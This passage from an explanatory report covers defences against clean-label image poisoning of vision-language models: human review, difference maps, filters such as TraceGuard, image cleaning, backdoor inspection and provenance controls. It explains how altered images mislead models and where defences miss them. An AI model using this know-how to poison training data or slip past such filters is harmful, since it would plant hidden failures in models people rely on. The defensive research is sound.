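The Kansas students spotted more altered images, and raised fewer false alarms, when they could see the originals. A reviewer can sometimes make the same comparison by searching the web for other copies of a picture. Xu and colleagues gathered their source photographs online by keyword, and Jian and Yang took their pictures of cars and traffic lights from Visual Genome, a public research dataset, so unaltered copies of both existed for a reviewer to find. A search finds nothing if the picture has never appeared elsewhere, as with an unpublished photograph or a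 newly generated image.

If each search takes 30 seconds, checking all 3,550 images in the earlier example would take about 30 hours. Checking only the 217 that a forewarned reviewer would flag would take less than two hours.

Copies of the same photograph often differ for innocent reasons, because websites resize and recompress what people upload. A reviewer who trusts the photographer's or news agency's own site can replace the dataset's file with one from there, without having to work out which copy someone has altered.

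### Making faint changes visible

Once the reviewer has both copies, software can subtract one from the other and amplify the result. Multiplying the differences by ten and displaying them on a grey background turns a change of 5 levels into one of 50, which is easy to see. This also amplifies differences caused by recompression, but those are usually small in plain areas such as sky, so strong speckle there would be suspicious.

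When there is no original to compare against, software can subtract a smoothed copy of the picture from the picture itself. The resulting noise map contains any added grain, but also camera noise, compression marks, and natural texture such as fur. A reviewer would need to know what a normal map looks like for that kind of picture.

Researchers don't appear to have tested whether either kind of map helps people find poisons, but two related experiments suggest that people need such help. In *On the Detection of Digital Face Manipulation* (2019), ten people judged 110 real and manipulated faces and outlined the parts that looked altered. They relied on cues such as large flaws and strange lighting, and missed subtle pixel differences that the researchers' software marked on its maps. In *Exploring Saliency Bias in Manipulation Detection* (2024), participants drew boxes around suspected edits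 in 130 spliced photographs, and did worse when the edit was in a part of the picture that attracts less attention. A map could direct reviewers to those parts.

A map's accuracy depends on the software that produces it, and existing forensic tools are designed to find other kinds of tampering. *Vis-Poison* (2026) tested one such tool, TruFor, on 180 images edited to mislead a model that looks up pictures when answering questions. TruFor blocked seven of them (3.89%). The edits changed the images' content rather than adding faint noise, so the result doesn't show how well TruFor would detect the poisons discussed here. It does show that developers should test a forensic tool on the relevant kind of alteration before relying on it.

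### Training reviewers

Warning people about fakes may not be enough. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), warning some participants about the typical flaws in deepfake videos did not significantly improve their performance. Participants were also overconfident, averaging 77.6% confidence but 65.6% accuracy. By contrast, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reports that people got better at detecting deepfake faces after training on the specific flaws that different image generators produce.

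For poisons, this suggests showing reviewers images altered at several strengths, on screens like the ones they will use. A team could also add known altered images to the test questions it already mixes into annotation jobs. Reviewers would get feedback, and the team would learn how many altered images reviewers miss. The team would have to make and label these images, then remove them before training.

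### Letting software choose the images

People miss rare targets and can't look at every image, so the most promising change is to have software rank the images and people inspect the top of the list. Security researchers usually design such software to remove images automatically, but a developer can use the same ranking to choose which images reviewers inspect.

Many of these programs look for outliers in a model's features, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces. A simple version measures how far each example is from its nearest neighbours. Jian and Yang tried three such methods on their poisoned preference data, with two versions of CLIP. A random 10% of a dataset should contain about 10% of the poisons. The best method caught 8.5% with one encoder and 12.9% with the other. The other two caught less than 1%, so the poisons looked more typical than most clean examples. One possible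 reason is that Jian and Yang could use the same altered image in several examples, which would make those examples close neighbours.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *TraceGuard* that although each poison can look normal on its own, a successful attack needs many poisons to push the model in the same direction, which should leave a pattern across the dataset. Their software finds the ten image-text pairs whose images are most similar to a given image and checks whether their texts are similar too. It then does the reverse, starting from the text. If the encoder places an altered photograph of Joe Biden among photographs of Donald Trump, the photograph's neighbours will have captions about Trump, while its own caption will be closest to captions about Biden.

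The software also searches for phrases that recur unusually often, and checks whether removing a phrase would make a text fit better with the texts of similar images. It ranks all the pairs on each measure, finds those near the top of several rankings, and uses the data to calculate how many to remove. Users don't need to know which attack was used or how many pairs were poisoned.

The table shows how TraceGuard and three other filters did on the poisons from Xu and colleagues' method.

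| Filter | What it checks | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Whether CLIP's numbers for the image and text match | 0% | 5.2% |
| VDC | Whether a vision-language model finds the image and text consistent | 14% | 23.4% |
| Detect-CLIP | How isolated a pair is from its neighbours | 50% | 5.0% |
| TraceGuard | Patterns across many pairs | 100% | 7.4% |

Training on the data TraceGuard kept reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 0.2%. Removing the same number of clean examples at random left the rate at 98%. Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples.

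However, filtering lowered the model's accuracy on the unaltered version of the task from 90% to 72%. Accuracy fell just as far when Li and colleagues removed only the poisons and kept every clean example, so false alarms weren't the main cause. The poisons were correctly captioned, so they had probably also taught the model something useful, such as what Biden looks like.

### Combining the ranking with human judgement

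Suppose software with TraceGuard's rates examines the set of 3,550 images, 50 of which are poisons. It would select all 50 poisons and about 259 clean images, raising the share of poisons from about one in 70 to about one in six. At the Kansas students' rates for faint noise, a reviewer would flag about 39 of these 309 images, and 25 of those would be poisons. Without the software, the same reviewer would flag 217 images and also catch 25 poisons. Reviewing only the selected images would take 17 minutes instead of more than three hours.

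It would be safer for the reviewer to judge only whether an attack has taken place, and to leave out all the selected images if it has. A reviewer who decided which of those images to put back would miss about 25 of the 50 poisons, and restoring those might be enough for the attack to work.

This judgement matters because the software selects images even when none are poisoned. On clean datasets, TraceGuard removed 5 to 10% of the examples from a single source and 20% from a mixture of sources. A person could sometimes see that the selected images were just unusual, but couldn't rule out poisoning if its changes could be too faint to see.

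People and software may also make different mistakes. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* reports that people and a detection program were about equally accurate on deepfakes but were fooled by different features. Combining a person with a program would therefore help more than adding a second reviewer with the same weaknesses. A general-purpose AI model isn't necessarily a good choice for this, though. *Silent Branding Attack* reports that GPT-4o, when asked to review images poisoned with hidden logos, rejected them about as often as it wrongly rejected originals.

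Software ranking doesn't yet make human review practical for web-scale data. Five per cent of LAION-5B is about 290 million images, which would take one person about 134 working years to review at 3.3 seconds each. TraceGuard's detection was also uneven when poisons were rare. In a test with 600 poisons from four attacks among 100,000 examples, it caught at least 90% of the poisons from three attacks but less than 1% of those from the fourth.

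Some detectors learn from examples of known attacks instead. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) used ImageBind, an existing model, to turn images into numbers, then trained simple classifiers to separate clean images from altered ones. They tested the detectors on 176,200 images and three attacks. Such detectors need examples of an attack to learn from, so the design lets developers extend the system as new attacks appear.

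Influence scores, which estimate how much a training example pushes a model towards a particular behaviour, are easier to use after something has gone wrong. Before training, the developer doesn't know which behaviour to check. Once users report that the model misidentifies Trump as Biden, the developer can look for the examples that contributed most to that answer and have a person examine them. This takes more computing than a neighbour search, because the software has to estimate each example's effect on the model.

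### When the encoder and the text disagree

Several filters rely on poisoned images matching their captions poorly. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) uses CLIP to predict a numerical representation of the caption from each image, then flags pairs whose real captions are far from the prediction. This makes sense when a photograph of a dog has a caption about cats, but in a clean-label poison, a person sees that the picture and text agree.

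A filter could still find a mismatch if it used the same encoder that the attacker used to make the poison, because that encoder's numbers for the altered photograph of Biden fit a caption about Trump better than they fit the photograph's actual caption. A filter using an encoder that the changes don't affect would find nothing wrong.

The two text-matching filters in Li and colleagues' comparison did worse than chance on Xu and colleagues' poisons. CLIPScore removed 5% of the clean pairs and none of the poisons. VDC also removed a smaller share of the poisons than of the clean pairs. The poisons' captions describe their pictures clearly, so these pairs probably scored as better matched than most.

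TraceGuard compares pairs with their neighbours instead of relying on one match score, but its results still depended on the encoder.

| Encoder used by TraceGuard | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% | 7.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% | 11.3% |
| CLIP RN50 | 2% | 5.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% | 49.9% |
| SigLIP Base | 100% | 7.4% |

No encoder was best for every attack. Switching from CLIP RN50 to CLIP ViT-B/16 lowered recall from 100% to 1% for one attack and raised it from 0% to 99.6% for another.

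A developer could therefore run the check with several encoders, including the one in the model they are about to train. Images for which the encoders give different results would be good candidates for human review. This should help most when a poison affects one encoder strongly and others weakly. Xu and colleagues found that poisons made with one model still worked on another, though usually less well. Jian and Yang's poisons raised the success rate on other models, compared with unaltered images, by 12 to 20 percentage points for Trump and Biden and by 41 to 59 points for traffic lights. Two encoders may thus give the same wrong result for a poisoned image.

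### Cleaning every image

A developer can also process every image before training to try to destroy the changes without having to find them. JPEG compression is the easiest way, since it removes much of the finest detail and takes little computation. When Xu and colleagues compressed all their training images, the attack still worked in three of the four tasks. It still worked in all four when they randomly cropped and resized images during training, a common technique called augmentation.

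Jian and Yang's results also varied by task. Compression kept the attack's success low in the car-colour task, even when they added more poisons. After compression, the Trump and Biden attack still worked well with a moderate number of poisons, and the traffic-light attack worked with a larger number. Augmentation often raised the number of poisons needed. The traffic-light attack had succeeded 98% of the time with poisons equal to 2% of the clean set, but with augmentation it needed 4% to succeed about 90% of the time.

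In Jian and Yang's tests, neither compression nor augmentation noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images. Both are therefore worth using as precautions, but a developer can't assume that they have made a dataset safe.

A stronger way to clean images is to redraw them. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes a generative model that represents each part of an image with the closest match from a fixed list of learned patterns, then rebuilds the image from those patterns. This removes small pixel changes that don't alter which pattern is chosen. Redrawing takes more computing than compression and could damage small print or other details that a vision-language model needs to learn from.

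*To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. To protect pictures from unwanted training, the researchers added small changes to the images and short phrases to their texts so that models trained on them would perform badly. The person publishing the data wants these changes to survive a developer's attempts to remove them. The researchers report that their protection withstood both simple transformations and purification, in which a generative model tries to restore the clean image, though they note that purification can partly defeat earlier protections. The aim differs from that of a targeted poison, but the findings suggest that how well cleaning works depends on how the changes were made.

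Other defences change the training process instead of the images. In Li and colleagues' comparison, one called RobustIT reduced the success of Xu and colleagues' attack by 89.5 percentage points and accuracy on the unaltered task by 13.7 points. Against another attack, it reduced success by 96.6 points but ordinary performance by 92.4 points, which would make the model useless.

### Inspecting the model

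People can sometimes find signs of poisoning in a finished model that they would have missed in the data. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) tested this in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* with 15 people who had a computer science background and basic knowledge of machine learning. Each person saw ten classifiers labeled clean or poisoned, then judged 50 others. The poisoned ones gave a wrong answer whenever a small visible patch appeared in a picture.

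One group of five used an interactive tool. The software first made the classifier less sensitive to random noise, then altered test pictures until the classifier's predictions changed. With a poisoned classifier, the altered pictures often contained blotches of colour that resembled the attacker's patch. Participants cut out a suspicious area, pasted it onto other pictures and marked the classifier as poisoned if its predictions changed.

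The group whose tool included the noise step was right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for a second group whose tool left it out. A third group, which had only heat maps showing which parts of a picture influenced the classifier, was right 52% of the time. With five people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the first and third groups is large.

Training combines the effects of all the poisoned images in one place, the model. Someone reviewing the data may have to find 50 altered images among thousands and usually can't confirm a suspicion, whereas someone inspecting the model can test a suspicion directly by seeing whether the model's answers change. Sun and colleagues add that an analyst's time costs little compared with training and running a model. They also argue that a human judge is useful because attackers could build triggers to fool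 a fully automatic checker.

Their tool works only for visible patches, and they excluded classifiers with other triggers, such as colour filters. Clean-label attacks are harder to find this way. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that no tested method reliably identified the class that a clean-label attacker wanted the model to choose. The researchers adjusted one of their own methods to find this class for one attack, but the adjusted version failed on attacks with wrong labels and rated clean models as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

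Xu and colleagues' attack makes a model misidentify ordinary photographs of Trump, so there is no trigger to find. A tester can discover the problem by showing the model such photographs and asking who is in them. Standard tests didn't reveal it, so developers need tests on subjects that an attacker might choose, such as politicians, warning lights and traffic signals. These tests take little effort, but they only catch attacks on subjects that someone thought to include.

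### Controlling where images come from

Controls on where images come from can stop poisons before they reach reviewers. Jian and Yang note that poisons can enter training data through examples contributed by outsiders. A developer can record who supplied each file and compute its cryptographic hash on arrival. Both steps take little effort, but the hash, like those in CommonPool, reveals only changes made after it was computed.

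A publisher can also digitally sign a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Resizing or recompressing the file breaks an ordinary signature, so developers need to check the signature before processing the image. Most pictures on the web are unsigned, and a signature doesn't show that the signer is honest. Signatures are therefore more practical for a small instruction-tuning set from known suppliers than for a web-scale corpus.

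Limiting how many images each contributor can supply makes an attack more work. With a limit of ten, an attacker who needed 50 poisoned images would have to open at least five accounts, and identity checks would make those accounts harder to get. The limit would also exclude most of what a museum or photo agency could offer, so a developer might exempt organisations it has vetted.

Records of origin also help a developer follow up on an image that looks tampered with. The developer can hold back everything from the same contributor and show those images to a reviewer together, which makes a shared texture easier to notice. But many software flags from one source don't prove that anyone tampered with it. In a poison-free mixture, TraceGuard removed 41% of the examples from one web-caption dataset and only 6% of those from a set with captions written by people. Li and colleagues warn against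 treating removal as evidence of a contributor's bad intent. A fairer test is to compare the contributor's images with trusted ones from a similar source.
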